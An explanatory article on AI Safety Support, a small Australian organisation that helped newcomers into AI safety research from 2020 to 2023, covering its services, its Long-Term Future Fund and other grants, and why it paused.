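# AI Safety Support and its Long-Term Future Fund grants

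## What was AI Safety Support, and what gap was it meant to fill?

AI Safety Support (AISS) was a small organisation, legally based in Australia, that helped people get started in AI safety research, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Its work was field-building, which means bringing people into a research field and supporting them there rather than doing the research. JJ Hepburn and Linda Linsefors started AISS in 2020. Linsefors left in 2021, and Hepburn announced an indefinite pause in July 2023. The public record is thin, consisting mostly of a few funders' reports and posts and comments on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money).

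### Getting into the field in 2020

The field was tiny. A later overview, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated that about $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, compared with billions on making AI more capable. It also estimated that around 300 people worked directly on the problem, two thirds of them in technical research and the rest in strategy, policy or advocacy. That second estimate is for when the overview was written, so the number of people in 2020 was probably lower.

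In early 2021 AISS ran a survey on career bottlenecks that asked people for a wish list. Linsefors's *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses* (2021) collects her replies, which bluntly describe what newcomers faced. Junior researchers generally got no job security. Internships were usually very competitive, as were research engineer posts at companies such as DeepMind, though those posts had lower formal requirements. Few professors worked on AI safety, but more and more universities had a postdoc or PhD student interested in it. Nobody knew exactly what a safety researcher had to know. In her view, having your own research ideas mattered most for getting hired, and even internships often required a research proposal. This was difficult for applicants without a supervisor, since people normally learn to write proposals in the kind of position they were applying for.

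One respondent just wanted decent pay, job security and visible results. Linsefors suggested that anyone who needed financial security should pursue a well-paid career in another field, save, and later use the savings to pay themselves or another safety researcher a salary.

The other way in was to work alone on a grant. Linsefors recommended that someone looking for positions with lower educational requirements apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to "make your own path". The LTFF is one of several funds run by EA Funds, a grant-making body in the effective altruism community. It pays for work on the long-term future, much of it on AI safety. A handful of fund managers, some with other jobs, evaluate the applications. Its budget was also small. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) gives its spending for all of 2020 as $1.4 million, with hopes of $3–8 million for the following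 year.

That document is a payout report, the LTFF's public account of the grants it made in a given period. Payout reports list who got money, how much and for what, and the fund manager who handled an application often explains the decision under their own name, including any doubts. These reports are the best evidence of how the fund reasoned, but they leave out the applications it turned down. By mid-2021, grantees could also opt out of a public report, and they saw the text before publication.

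*July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) gives a good idea of what living on such grants was like. James Bernardi received eight months' salary to do technical safety research with a doctoral student at Oxford. Joe Collman, an independent researcher, received $35,000 after earlier LTFF grants in November 2019 and September 2020, or about one application every ten months. Adam Gleave, the fund manager on that grant, thought the work had produced valuable insights but warned that he would give more weight to concrete output if Collman applied again. The fund was open to beginners. Evan Hubinger, another manager, wrote that he generally favoured paying for people who shared the field's concerns and wanted to build skills in machine learning. But applicants had to know that the fund existed and think of themselves as people who might apply. When AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory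 course, asked 61 participants about their next steps, only two said they would look for funding, a result that *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* describes as surprising.

### The gap

Linsefors and Hepburn wanted to fill gaps in what they called the "career pipeline", the stages between a first interest in AI safety and paid work on it. They offered practical support to early-career researchers and people moving from other work, to help them meet the community and find out whether the career suited them. Later descriptions of AISS also include independent researchers, who work without an institution's backing, among the people it supported.

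Other groups already helped with parts of the path into AI safety work, and AI Safety Support (AISS) listed them on its website as friends. The AISafety.com Reading Group met every week. AI Safety Camp brought collaborators together, had them settle on a concrete proposal, and let them try research during a nine-day retreat. CEEALAR, the former EA Hotel in the north-west of England, housed people while they studied or worked on charitable projects. Robert Miles made YouTube videos. These were useful to people who knew which one they needed, but the field seems to have lacked someone a stranger could ask what to do next. AISS let anyone new to the field book a call with either of its two founders. It also ran events, a mentorship scheme and a collection of resources, but the calls show most clearly what the founders thought was missing.

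They also decided not to select the people they helped. CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd* (2026), a profile that draws on public registers and the organisation's website, lists "helping instead of vetting" as one of AISS's principles. AISS would help people without first asking them to prove their worth, and regardless of disagreements about how to approach the problem. An early version of EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* similarly describes an organisation that supports "everyone who wants to work on this problem". Internships, PhD places and LTFF grants, by contrast, all involved someone judging the applicant. Linsefors had seen a risk in this openness early on. When she announced a series of online meetings in *AI Safety Discussion Days* (2020), she set no minimum level for taking part, and she worried most that the conversation would sink to the level of the least informed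 person in it.

A commenter on Hepburn's *Shutting down AI Safety Support* (2023) praised AISS for filling gaps for people without a close connection to the "inner circles" of AI safety, and added that the need is less obvious within those circles. If that is right, raising money for this work was awkward, because the people best placed to fund it were the least likely to have needed it.

The survey offers some evidence that the gap existed. In a comment on the analysis of AISS's data, Linsefors later recalled that a substantial fraction of respondents had asked for help or resources that already existed. She could not remember the exact share and guessed that it was between 20% and 70%. That range is too wide to support a firm conclusion, but even the low end would mean that one in five respondents didn't know about something that was already available. According to the analysis, academics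 mostly wanted reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people in industry were more interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and things that would impress employers. The groups were small, ranging from 27 to 89 people depending on the question. Linsefors estimated that half of all respondents came from Miles's audience, so the survey reached many interested outsiders, the group AISS cared about, but it shouldn't be treated as a sample of future researchers.

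Many people did lack information, but it is much less clear that this was what held them back, because telling more people about a competitive internship does not create more internships. Linsefors's replies had the same limit. She could send a link to people who wanted a reading list, an online course or free computing time, but for those who wanted pay and job security, she could only ask anyone with access to lots of money to get in touch. AISS could make paid positions easier to reach, but two people living on donations could do little about how few positions there were.

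### How it began

AISS grew out of online events. Linsefors had planned to hold an "unconference" on technical AI safety, a meeting whose participants set the programme, at CEEALAR in Blackpool. Because of the pandemic, it was held online instead, as Web-TAISU, from 13 to 17 May 2020. It went well enough that two weeks later she announced a monthly follow-up, starting on 7 June. She wrote the announcement in the first person singular, as her own project. AISS's later page for the series, *Discussion Days*, lists "Linda or JJ" as host.

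The AISS web page also dates from May 2020. One founder had spent most of their working time on the project since April, and the other since June. Both had organised similar things before, including AI Safety Camps. In October they set up an incorporated association in Australia, a simple legal form for clubs and other non-profit groups. Linsefors introduced the organisation to the wider community in an EA Forum post dated 19 November, when it was half a year old.

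Neither founder seems to have used a formal title in these early posts. Both took calls and hosted events. The joint arrangement lasted about a year. In her comment on the survey analysis, Linsefors wrote that she "had to leave AISS a few months later", under bad circumstances that she said were not the fault of anyone working there. She did not explain further. The exact date is undocumented, but she most likely left in mid-2021. In late May she was still posting survey replies in which she referred to AISS as "we", though she had written most of that text as an email some weeks before. By July the LTFF was paying a salary to Hepburn alone, and Hubinger described the organisation's future as unclear.

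### Living on donations

At first AISS had no large funder. The founders said in November 2020 that they could not do the work while holding separate jobs, and they could not charge fees because the people they helped were mostly students with little or no income. They asked for donations through Patreon and Ko-fi, two websites for regular small payments, and planned to spend most of the money on their salaries. A fairly large donation they had been counting on had been delayed, and they did not know for how long. Earlier that year they had put several projects on hold, including the career survey, until they could be sure of a year's funding. How much they raised in 2020 is undocumented.

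Tax was a further problem. Two people, one in Canada and one in the United States, had pledged money on condition that they could deduct it, which a new Australian group could not offer. The usual remedy is fiscal sponsorship. *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* explains that a project makes an agreement with an established non-profit, which holds the project's money, provides contracts, pays salaries and expenses, files the returns and checks that the spending serves a charitable purpose. The project can then operate without setting up its own non-profit. Rethink Charity took on this role for AISS. Donors in the two countries gave to Rethink Charity and told it the money was meant for AISS.

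Larger sums could also reach AISS through another charity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $200,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn for AISS, with Rethink Charity as the receiving charity. It also lists $675,000 from Tallinn for the LTFF, through the Centre for Effective Altruism, so AISS shared a donor with the fund it would later apply to.

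### One name, several legal bodies

"AI Safety Support" can mean the project or one of the legal bodies around it, and the difference matters when tracing its funding. The LTFF's report for July 2021 names the grantee as "AISS Inc". Australian incorporated associations normally carry "Inc" in their names, so this was presumably the association from October 2020, although none of the people involved said so explicitly. AI Safety Support Ltd is a registered charity in New South Wales, with the Australian Business Number 72 653 039 984. CivicGraph dates its founding to 2020, but this appears to be the project's start date, since the yearly accounts on the same page begin in 2021. It is unclear whether the company replaced the association or existed alongside it. There is also an American body, Ashgro Inc. Intellispect's *Ashgro Inc*, a page of US tax-filing data, lists AISS as one of Ashgro's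 programmes and a Jason Hepburn as Ashgro's president.

The accounts of AI Safety Support Ltd include money it handled for other projects, so they greatly overstate the AI Safety Support project's own budget. The company's revenue, presumably in Australian dollars, rose from $154,000 in 2021 to $3.0 million in 2022 and $5.7 million in 2023. CivicGraph also shows that in 2023 it passed on $4.7 million as grants, nearly all of it abroad, and employed the equivalent of 2.3 full-time staff. AISS had needed a fiscal sponsor in 2020, but by 2023 it was acting as one for other projects. Much of the money belonged to MATS, a programme that trains and mentors new alignment researchers. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* (2022) records $1,538,000 for MATS in a single month. The AI Safety Support project itself ran out of funding in 2023, and Hepburn paused it, saying that the company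 would go on supporting the other projects in its care.

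## What did it offer people trying to enter the field?

AISS offered its help for free, and most of it needed only a web page and someone's time. In late 2020 a newcomer could book a call, join an online meeting, ask for a mentor or search a long page of links. AISS later added health coaching, a newsletter and a public database of training programmes. The company also handled money and paperwork for other projects. Most of the start dates for these services are on record, but few of the end dates are.

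### Calls, meetings and mentors

In its introduction on the EA Forum, AI Safety Support (2020) was modest about the founders' calls, admitting that it didn't have all the answers but thought it could probably provide "a better map of the career landscape". The calls continued after Linsefors left. In January 2023, Hepburn wrote in AI Safety Support's *Announcing aisafety.training* that the organisation had for some time been using an internal list of programmes and events in its "free career coaching calls". So by then a caller could find out what was open and when to apply.

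The Discussion Days began as a monthly meeting in June 2020 and ran twice a month by November. The meeting on the second Monday lasted from 18:00 to 21:30 UTC, for people in Europe, Africa and the Americas. The one on the fourth Monday, which skipped December, lasted from 08:00 to 11:30 UTC, for people in Asia, the Pacific, Europe and Africa. Each had a talk, an icebreaker session and breakout discussions about whatever participants had on their minds.

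The meetings focused on ongoing research. Anyone who wanted feedback on an idea could give the talk or raise the idea in a breakout group, and others could just listen. The chance to get feedback was probably valuable, because people working alone have few ways to find out whether their research ideas are any good, and Linsefors considered those ideas very important for getting hired. The record contains no attendance figures and no date for the last meeting. AISS also kept a shared calendar of all the online events it knew of on AI safety and related subjects, including events run by others, and asked readers to report any it had missed.

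The mentorship scheme began as an experiment. AISS had spoken to some people who wanted a mentor and others who were interested in being one, so it offered to match them. Sign-up closed on 30 November 2020, the founders planned to pair people during December, and mentoring could start in January at the earliest. As a rule of thumb, a third-year PhD student or an independent researcher with a few publications was experienced enough to be a mentor, because the field was so new that such a person was already ahead of most. There were no requirements for mentees, though AISS asked them to be as specific as possible about what they wanted. People could sign up as both mentor and mentee.

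AISS had said a second round would depend entirely on interest in the first. In spring 2021 Linsefors expected to hold another but did not know when, which suggests the first had gone reasonably well. It is unclear whether the second took place, or how many pairs the first produced.

Between events, people could talk on the AI Alignment Slack, a group-chat workspace. Andrei Alexandru created it, and AI Safety Support's founders helped it grow. They also ran two channels there for the Discussion Days, one of them for putting further questions to the most recent speaker. Other channels helped people find study partners, introduce themselves or discuss a particular subfield. Another was for graduate school applications. AI Safety Support thought it would be good for students interested in AI safety to end up in the same programmes, and to do that they needed to know where the others were applying.

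### Links, dates and deadlines

Linsefors tried to list all the study guides, research agendas and similar material scattered around the internet on one page, Lots of Links, which she has maintained sporadically since. The December 2024 version includes local groups on six continents, courses, PhD advice, research agendas, books, podcasts and funders. Next to the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she warns that the board includes jobs at companies such as OpenAI that work to make AI more capable, and asks readers not to apply for them.

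The page is long and works best for people who already know what they are looking for, which is how Linsefors intends it to be used. She sends newcomers who feel overwhelmed to AI Safety Quest, a volunteer guidance project, or tells them to read the highlighted links and ignore the rest. In 2020 they would have booked a call with her or Hepburn. In *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources*, one user called the page "great" but regretted that readers could not comment on it or share their reflections.

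In November 2020, before it had its own newsletter, AISS pointed people to the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised research, and to an 80,000 Hours group. By January 2023 AISS had a newsletter, which carried a monthly reminder of upcoming events. Its number of subscribers is undocumented.

That same month AISS made its internal list public as aisafety.training. Visitors could see programmes, conferences and other events as a table, along a timeline or by application deadline, and could use a form to add anything missing. According to *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, a contributor known as plex made the site using AISS's database. Hepburn hoped that people would rely less on word of mouth and that organisers would use the site to plan around each other's dates. AISS also asked for volunteers who could reliably spend a few hours a week maintaining it. Users could later choose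 daily or weekly emails about changes. The site kept running after AISS paused, and in May 2024 Robertson announced that its newsletter had merged with that of a sister site (*Weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training programs*, 2024).

### Health coaching

AISS also offered health coaching. Shay Gestal had already been giving free, ongoing sessions to people working on AI safety, and in December 2021 she announced that a donation-funded partnership with AISS let her take on many more. The LTFF made a grant for this work too. Clients began with a 15-minute introductory call, then worked with her to change their habits and lifestyle, in the hope that being healthier would help them get more done. Gestal said she was not a doctor and did not diagnose, treat or prescribe.

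The coach published three testimonials from satisfied clients she chose to quote. One had had fatigue and joint problems for about two years and had made almost no progress with doctors. This client was still unwell but believed they now had a solid grasp of what was going wrong. Another had worked with her for several months on chronic knee pain, and the third praised her questions, which led to clear next steps. The testimonials make it believable that some people felt better, but none of the clients mentions getting more research done.

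### What newcomers asked for

The Career Bottlenecks Survey is the closest thing to a study of the people AISS wanted to help. Besides the wish list, it asked respondents about their current situation, what information they lacked, what would help them and why they were not working on AI safety. AISS never analysed the answers. Linsefors left before doing so, and the results came out only after someone working on a separate field-building project asked for the data, more than a year later.

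*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares respondents in industry with those in academia. It has answers about missing information from 38 people in industry and 27 in academia, and answers about what would help from 89 and 31 respectively. The total number of respondents is unpublished, but it must be at least 120. The analysis at first described them as people AISS had worked with before. Linsefors corrected this in a comment, saying that most had had no earlier contact with AISS, which had spread the survey as widely as it could.

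The analysis also found that academics were less concerned about funding than people in industry, which it described as surprising. This could simply be because a doctoral student or postdoc usually has an income already and can turn some of their research towards safety, while an engineer may have to give up a salary. With about 30 academics in the sample and a blurry line between the two groups, the finding could also be noise.

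Linsefors's replies to the wish lists, which she emailed to respondents before AI Safety Support published them, show what AISS's advice was like. One respondent believed that economics had a lot to offer but struggled to see any opportunities. Linsefors agreed with both points. She said no established line of AI safety research built on economics, so the respondent would have to find their own research questions. She admitted this was hard and offered to help. Another respondent wanted a "cure for executive function issues", meaning trouble with planning, starting and finishing things, and Linsefors listed three coaching services, including Gestal's.

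A third person wished for academic journals on AI safety. Linsefors replied that there weren't any, but that the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss their work, was better. She thought that peer review "sucks" and complained that journals don't even have a comment section. But she added that some people she respected disagreed, and that many AI conferences had a safety workshop where one could publish. A student who hopes to become a professor will probably need publications that a hiring committee recognises.

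The replies are frank and often useful, but Linsefors included only wishes she had some useful response to. The only commenter on the post asked whether she would also publish the ones she couldn't answer. Nobody replied, and EA Forum's list of posts about AISS contains no such follow-up. A follow-up would have been valuable because it would have shown where existing resources fell short and somebody needed to build something new.

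### Hepburn's advice on starting and applying

In July 2021 Hepburn also advised people who wanted to work independently to stop preparing and do a project. Hepburn thought many beginners put this off because they feel they first need more mathematics or programming, a mentor, or an idea that will interest others. If someone spends six months on a research project that fails, the field is no worse off than if they had spent the time on textbooks, and they will have learned a good deal about running a project. They can learn a technique when a problem requires it, which Hepburn found far more effective than learning it out of context.

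The method began with reading papers to get distracted. Readers were supposed to skip the summaries, write down whatever seemed unclear, missing or wrong, and follow it up. If no good explanation existed, writing one would itself be a contribution. Eventually they would find one question hard to stop thinking about, and that was the project to work on, even if nobody else seemed to care.

Commenters mostly liked this, but one pointed out that some people are not hesitant enough. Someone who attempts a project in deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and error) without first taking a course may not realize they are out of their depth. They may blame the difficulty of the field when their software has altered the reward signal without warning, or never hear of the standard tools for seeing what a training run is doing. Courses prevent such mistakes. Hepburn accepted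 that the advice, like medicine, would not suit everybody, but would still tell anyone who was unsure to start with the harder thing and fall back on the course if necessary. That only works if people can tell when they are failing, and the commenter's point was that some can't. A mentor or an audience at a Discussion Day could have helped them notice.

Hepburn also wrote about applications. *Enabling more feedback* appeared on the EA Forum in December 2021. *The Application is not the Applicant* followed a month later and begins with Hepburn's experience of hiring in 2021, when Hepburn's team offered a conversation and feedback to everyone who had not reached the interview stage. Some of these applicants would easily have been among the top few candidates if their applications had shown who they were.

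The post attributes this to reviewers' incentives and lack of time. An organisation suffers when it accepts a bad candidate but hardly notices when it rejects a good one, so reviewers have to be accurate about the people they accept and can tolerate mistakes about the rest. Having too little time also pushes them to look for reasons to reject. An applicant should therefore treat rejection as weak evidence about their own ability and check what the reviewer actually read. Hepburn recommended assuming that the reviewer is "incredibly lazy" and will not look anything up, and reading guides written for reviewers, which include information missing from guides for applicants. Gossip about rejected grants calls for the same caution, because the application may have described a rather different project from the one the applicant talks about.

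In a later post, *Uncommon career advice*, Hepburn added that people should apply too often rather than too rarely, because they learn more from another real application than from a few extra hours of study in their own field. Hepburn also recommended that they draft applications for jobs they might want years later, to see what they still lack.

A better application mostly helps one person get ahead of another. Hepburn's hiring story gives a reason to think the advice could still do some good overall, because clearer applications help reviewers pick the right people. But the story is about one hiring round, and Hepburn gives no numbers.

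### Did it work?

The most positive evidence comes from the comments under JJ Hepburn's closing announcement in July 2023. One person had used the fiscal sponsorship, health coaching, newsletter and Slack, found them all "super helpful", and called Lots of Links one of their favourite resources. The commenter who praised AISS for filling gaps for outsiders gave the example of having somebody friendly to explain how the field fitted together. Someone else had discussed with Hepburn the possibility of AISS sponsoring UK work visas within a year or two, and said the closure might affect their decision to move there. People who had got nothing out of AISS had little reason to comment on its farewell post, so the comments show that several people valued the services but are weak evidence about the typical user.

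Later posts that link to Hepburn's *The Application is not the Applicant* include an AI safety starter pack from March 2022 and a 2023 review by the Centre for Effective Altruism team that supports university groups.

AISS appears never to have published how many calls it held, how many people came to its events or what any of them did afterwards. Later careers would have been hard to credit to it anyway, because many users must also have had help from AI Safety Camp, 80,000 Hours or friends. Some may not have known they were using AISS at all; the commenter who listed four services suspected that they had used others without knowing AISS was behind them. The best reason to think the calls were useful is still Linsefors's rough recollection of how many survey respondents asked for things that already existed, since one conversation can tell a person about those things at very little cost.

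## What did the Long-Term Future Fund grant it, and on what reasoning?

The LTFF's published reports list two grants to AISS or Hepburn, totaling $105,000. The fund gave $25,000 in July 2021 for six months of Hepburn's salary, and $80,000 in February 2022 for health coaching. It explained only the salary grant, in two short paragraphs by Evan Hubinger, the fund manager responsible.

### Six months' salary

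In the July 2021 payout report, Bergal and colleagues say the grant to AISS Inc was for Hepburn to continue giving one-to-one support to early AI safety researchers and to "transition AI Safety Support". They don't explain what AISS was supposed to become. Linsefors had probably just left, so the transition could have meant reorganising AISS around one person, handing it to someone else or winding it down.

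Hubinger thought Hepburn was doing good work for people trying to get into the field. Without funding, Hepburn would probably have had to take a day job, which would have disappointed Hubinger. He called Hepburn "motivated, competent, and aligned", where "aligned" means roughly that Hepburn shared the field's concerns. Hubinger had no strong view on what Hepburn should do next, and thought other operations jobs would suit him too. The grant was partly meant to give Hepburn time to decide.

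This was mostly a bet on Hepburn. AISS's future was unclear, and Hubinger wanted Hepburn to have an income whatever happened to it. Such bets were normal for the LTFF. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) describes the managers' plan to keep focusing on individuals and small projects, which ordinary donors can't easily fund and large funders often passed over. In July 2021 Hubinger also recommended $27,645 for Andrei Alexandru, presumably the creator of the AI Alignment Slack, to take a master's degree in machine learning. Alexandru was not yet very knowledgeable or experienced, but Hubinger wrote that AI safety "absolutely needs more researchers right now". That is also a reason to fund Hepburn's calls, although Hubinger doesn't make the connection.

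Hubinger's write-up gives little evidence. It has no figures for how many people Hepburn had helped or what became of them. The same report explains more fully a $177,000 grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was leaving Oxford University to become a separate non-profit. Asya Bergal, the LTFF's chair, named several pieces of the centre's research that she had found informative, and guessed that most of its impact came from training people who went on to do good work. That grant was seven times as large, so it deserved a longer explanation, and Hubinger may have known more than he published. The LTFF relied heavily on this kind of personal judgement. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a later announcement, describes the fund's track record as mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement.

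Hubinger also doesn't mention a worry that another manager, Oliver Habryka, raised in September 2020 when recommending $60,000 for Robert Miles's videos. Habryka saw at least a 5% chance that it was bad for the field to grow at that point, because a bigger field might be harder to coordinate, spread more bad ideas and attract too many people without the background or talent to contribute much. He recommended the grant anyway, partly because he trusted Miles to be careful in how he introduced people to the subject. AISS didn't vet anyone, so the worry applied to it at least as strongly. But Habryka thought the risk was small, and in the same report he called field-building particularly neglected and valuable.

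The $25,000 was about 2.5% of the $982,469 in the July 2021 report, and the eleventh largest of its 18 grants. The only other six-month salary in the report was $27,819 for Thomas Moynihan, who was writing a book about the history of longtermist thinking. Hepburn's pay was equivalent to $50,000 a year. How the fund chose the $25,000 figure is undocumented. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule of thumb of offering people about 70% of what they would earn in industry, which would put Hepburn's industry salary at around $71,000. The managers may not have used that rule two years earlier.

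The July 2021 report gives two payout dates, 2 October 2021 in its heading and July 2021 in its introduction. July is the more plausible date for the grants, since the list covers those made through that month. The introduction describes the report as "substantially delayed", and October may be when it came out.

### Health coaching

The $80,000 grant is listed under Hepburn's own name in a table in the April 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues, with a decision date of February 2022. A one-line summary describes it as health coaching to improve the health and wellbeing, "and thus capacity/productivity", of people working on AI safety. The report gives no reason for the decision. This was common, as the report covers 327 grants over sixteen months and the managers wrote at length about only fifteen. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues had already warned in *December 2021* that most future grants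 would get a single sentence, because the number of grants was growing and managers were short of time. Still, the grant was more than twice the period's average of about $37,000.

Shay Gestal had announced her donation-funded coaching partnership with AISS about two months before the LTFF's decision, so the grant did not start the coaching but most likely let it continue or expand. It is unclear how long the money was meant to last or how much of it went to Gestal.

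Other grants give some idea of why the managers might have liked the proposal. In late 2021 Hubinger recommended $30,000 to free up an anonymous researcher's time, and wrote that many people doing good work in AI safety were investing too little in their own productivity. Adam Gleave wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report that he would be very excited to pay $50 for an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, would still weakly favour paying $100, and would lean against paying $200.

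At $100 an hour, an $80,000 coaching grant would have to produce 800 extra hours of research. If Gestal had twenty regular clients for a year (the real number is unpublished), each would need to gain 40 hours, or less than an hour a week. That sounds achievable for someone whose sleep or chronic pain improves. But Gleave's $100 figure was for researchers with a suitable track record, and Gestal offered sessions to anyone working on AI safety.

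Gleave also said he would rather have ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research than eleven who each produce one, because every additional person makes communication harder and the field's reputation depends partly on how good its average researcher is. This is a decent argument for coaching people who already work in the field, but it gives less support to the rest of AISS's work, which was mostly helping new people join.

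Timing may have helped too. At the end of 2022 the LTFF raised its funding bar, the expected value an application must reach to be funded. Bergal estimated that 28% of the grants from earlier that year would have failed to meet the new bar, but it is unclear whether the coaching grant would have been among them.

### Were there any other LTFF grants?

The fund's reports name no other grants to AISS or Hepburn. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) lists a payout date of 15 April, before AISS had a web page. The September 2020 report names all of its grantees, and AISS isn't among them. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) has only one anonymous grantee, a PhD student. AISS therefore almost certainly received nothing from the LTFF in 2020. It could still have applied and been rejected, and the managers sometimes referred applicants to private donors who didn't publish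 their grants.

The May 2021 report lists no grant to AISS either. It includes $85,000 for AI Safety Camp, a separate organisation with a similar name. The two anonymous grants in that report were for research and a PhD.

The fund's grant lists are less complete after July 2021. Two grantees asked to be left out of the December 2021 report, and 52 more, who received $1.41 million in total, did the same for January 2022 to April 2023. Several others are listed anonymously. An unlisted grant to AISS is possible, but there is no sign of one.

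The EA Forum's entry on AISS lists only $25,000 from EA Funds as of July 2022, and cites only the July 2021 report. The LTFF had approved the coaching grant five months earlier, but the report that lists it also gives the fund's reserves on 3 July 2023, so that report must have come out about a year after the entry's total was calculated. Someone later edited the entry to record that AISS had closed, but didn't update the total. A search of the newer report for "AI Safety Support" would also miss the coaching grant, because the table lists it only under Hepburn's name.

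### Larger sums from other funders

AISS's best-documented large award was the $200,000 from Jaan Tallinn that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. It was eight times the LTFF's salary grant and was not tied to a particular project. Six Recommenders estimated how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. Tallinn and the other funder, Jed McCaleb, then decided how much weight to give each Recommender's judgement, and could adjust the final amounts. The process favoured applicants that at least one Recommender was excited about, but any Recommender could veto an official endorsement. Habryka, an LTFF manager, was one of the six, so he had at least the opportunity to look at AISS's application and did not block it. AISS ranked in the middle of Tallinn's 27 recommended grants, with about 2% of their $9.5 million total.

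The round took place in the first half of 2021, so the recommendation probably preceded the LTFF's grant in July. It is unclear why Hepburn would have needed a day job if $200,000 was on its way to AISS. The money may not have arrived yet, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some grants might never happen if they proved too difficult or slow to finalise. Or perhaps, with one founder gone, nobody was sure that AISS would survive to spend it. That would fit Hubinger's wish to support Hepburn regardless of what happened to the organisation.

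Hubinger doesn't mention Tallinn's money. Bergal wrote that Moynihan's salary was a bridge until another funder's grant came through, and Hubinger would probably have said the same of Hepburn's salary if he had seen it that way. The recommendation probably came before the LTFF grant, but neither funder says when AISS was actually paid, so which payment came first is unknown.

The next large award was $200,000 from the Future Fund, part of the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. EA Forum's entry gives this figure, citing the Future Fund's own list of grants. The Future Fund launched in February 2022, according to an American bankruptcy institute's summary of a Reuters story (ABI, 2023). The EA Forum entry included the grant by July, so it was made between those months.

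FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned the same day. Fortune (2022) reported that the team expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants. Some researchers never got money they had been promised, and others tried to return their grant money before a court could order them to.

According to the EA Forum entry, AISS had received the full $200,000 by July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed. If that is right, AISS didn't lose a promised payment, though it might have had to worry about returning the money. But the entry relies on a list of awards, and awards are not always paid. The Future Fund offered money to Our World in Data, a research website, but the website's trustees turned it down. Hepburn discusses AISS's lack of funds and its undecided 2023 application to the LTFF in *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, but doesn't mention FTX.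 It is unknown whether the collapse directly cost AISS anything.

If both $200,000 awards were paid in full, AISS received $505,000 from these three funders, about a fifth of it from the LTFF. That total excludes small donations and the gift for Gestal's coaching.

Much more money was granted in AISS's name but did not pay for its services. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that also provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, recommended $1,538,000 in November 2022 for the third cohort of the MATS training programme and $1,240,840 in June 2023 for the fourth. The awards continued after Hepburn paused AISS. Open Philanthropy (2024) lists $732,631 for November 2023 and $2,381,609 for May 2024, and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) records $709,567 for October 2024. The five awards total $6.6 million, about thirteen times what AISS received for its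 own work from the LTFF, Tallinn and the Future Fund combined.

In June 2022 the LTFF also gave MATS $316,000, three times the total of its two grants to Hepburn and AISS, and this time a manager, Caleb Parikh, explained why. He wrote that when MATS began, junior researchers had very few opportunities to try alignment research, and many of those were informal arrangements found through cold emails or at conferences. AISS had set out to help with the same problem, but Parikh believed that MATS had substantially increased the number of mentored positions, whereas AISS mostly helped people find and apply for positions that already existed. MATS also had many more qualified applicants than places, which gave the LTFF evidence of demand.

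## Why did it stop in 2023, and what outlived it?

On 30 July 2023 Hepburn announced on the EA Forum that AISS was on an "indefinite pause". Work had stopped a while before, and he wanted to make it official. He kept the post short because he suspected he would never publish one if he waited to write a proper explanation. He called it a pause because AISS might reopen some day, possibly with someone else in charge. Lack of funding was part of the reason for the pause but not all of it, and he said he wasn't looking for offers.

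Readers asked Hepburn whether he was burnt out and whether the money had run out. He said yes to both, and explained that AISS had run out of funding while waiting for the LTFF to decide on an application. When someone asked whether the LTFF had turned AISS down, the answer was that it still hadn't decided, and that funding wouldn't help by then. How much AISS requested and when it applied are undocumented, so it is unclear how long it waited.

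### Burnout or money?

Hepburn wrote in the comments that even if AISS got everything it had asked for, he would not want to run it the next time it needed funding. He later added that a core part of his decision was not wanting to be an applicant again.

In a later post about funding, he wrote that he had lost a lot of sleep waiting for a decision by someone on the other side of the planet. He worried about when he could send another follow-up email, because he didn't want to be pushy with the person who would decide whether he kept his job, and who was probably overwhelmed too. At some point he had given up without noticing.

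Another commenter on the announcement said that, as far as they knew, AISS had closed "100% because of lack of funding". They added that a project like this is hard to restart, because people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on. The two explanations overlap, since much of Hepburn's exhaustion came from trying to get funded. With a steady income, he might never have become so exhausted. But by July a grant would only have paid for one more stretch of work, during which AISS would have had to find a new leader.

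### How one funder's silence put off another

A few weeks before Hepburn learned why the LTFF was taking so long, he had been talking to someone who could have personally funded AISS for a year. This potential donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF still hadn't decided. They assumed the fund had enough money, so they took the delay to mean that its managers had some concern about AISS that the donor didn't know about.

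This was a sensible guess for someone who believed the fund had plenty of money. The LTFF's managers knew the field and saw far more applications than a private donor would, so a donor with little time could save effort by following them. But if a fund is short of money, a good application can wait as long as a doubtful one, so a donor can learn very little about the applicant from the delay.

A few days after announcing the pause, Hepburn found out that the LTFF had delayed its decision because it was low on funding. He reasoned that it would already have rejected AISS if the application had been below its normal funding bar. So the delay was, if anything, mildly good news about AISS, but the donor had taken it as bad news. Hepburn thought knowing this earlier could have been critical, because he could have told the donor, which might have helped with both AISS's and the LTFF's funding problems.

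The donor might still have said no, and Hepburn's is the only account of the conversation. But the LTFF could easily have sent an email explaining that the fund was short of money.

That is why he asked for better communication first and faster decisions second. He later wrote that an applicant who expects an answer in 90 days and gets it in 85 is better off than one who expects it in 30 and gets it in 35. The first can plan around the date. He thought published averages didn't help much, because someone who has waited longer than the average can't tell whether the answer will come tomorrow or in several months. If he applied for a grant again, he would set his own deadline and withdraw the application the day after it passed.

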